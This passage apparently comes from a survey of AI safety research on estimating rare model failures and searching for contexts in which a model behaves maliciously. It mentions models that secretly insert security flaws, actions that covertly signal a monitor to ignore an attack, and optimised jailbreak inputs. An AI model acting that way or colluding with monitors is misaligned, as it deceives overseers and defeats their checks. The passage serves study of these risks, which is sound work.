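The choice of distribution is also a problem. Wu and Hilton suggest one wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in use. A failure that only an attacker would trigger would then count towards the estimate. But to rule out a failure on a single prompt, like the fifty-word one in the earlier example, an estimate would have to distinguish $10^{-50}$ from zero, and nobody could check that by sampling. Relying on the estimate therefore means assuming that a method tested at one in a billion is still accurate at probabilities many orders of magnitude smaller.

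Forecasts from ordinary use avoid such tiny probabilities but cover less. Jones and colleagues used smaller sets of queries to predict the worst failures in large sets. They studied only growth in the number of queries, not changes in their source, and hope that past queries will often be representative of future ones. They also suggest updating the forecast during deployment by tracking the highest failure probability seen so far and estimating how much longer the system can run at low risk. This would reveal a gradual change in the queries, but an attacker with a new method could cause a failure before the forecast changed.

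### Searching for the context in which a model misbehaves

A more ambitious goal is to find the failing input itself. *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) considers a model that behaves well in one context but in some sense knows of a related one in which it would behave maliciously, for example by inserting a security flaw into a program. The task is to produce that related context. Success is easy to confirm by running the model on the context and looking at the output.

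A solution would help with several of the approaches above. If a debater avoids a counterargument during training, finding a context in which it would use that counterargument would expose the omission. If one model monitors another, a solution could find innocent-looking actions that secretly signal the monitor to ignore an attack. Buhl and colleagues also hope such a method could generate training data close enough to real use to extend their safety case to high-stakes settings.

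No such method exists. Irving, Bloom and Korbak write that "none of these approaches work yet", and think a solution would probably have to examine the model's internals. One idea is to find an internal pattern that produces bad behaviour, then search for natural inputs that activate it. UK AISI's list of open problems, *Probabilistic Methods*, includes the question of whether Wu and Hilton's results can be extended to this task.

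Even if a search finds an input that causes bad output, the model might not have harmful aims. Almost any language model produces bad outputs if someone optimises the input for long enough. A commenter on the post cites a result that controlling the internal representation of a single token can dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. If any bad output counted as a failure, almost every model would fail the test, and a developer could not tell a model with harmful aims from an ordinary one that someone had jailbroken.

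Commenters suggested several ways to narrow the search. One was to consider only plausible inputs, meaning text that a language model assigns a reasonably high probability. This would exclude strings of random characters, but not the many jailbreaks written in fluent English. It might also exclude a real trigger, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. Another was to look for scenarios that the model would treat as plausible and in which coherent reasoning leads it to behave badly. A third was to look for bad behaviour that continues over many steps instead of a single bad output.

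Irving thought that this last idea could be part of the answer, but expected that a strong jailbreak could also push a well-meaning model into sustained bad behaviour. He wanted a definition based on whether a model would fall into such behaviour "of its own accord", on inputs that nobody chose to mislead it, which again depends on a distribution of inputs.

A jailbroken model can do as much damage as a malicious one, but the two call for different remedies. A developer can respond to a jailbreak with filters and limits on access, but if the model is looking for opportunities to misbehave, the developer can no longer trust its good behaviour in tests. Even if a search finds no context in which the model misbehaves, to rely on that result the developer has to assume that the search was at least as thorough as any by an attacker or by the model.
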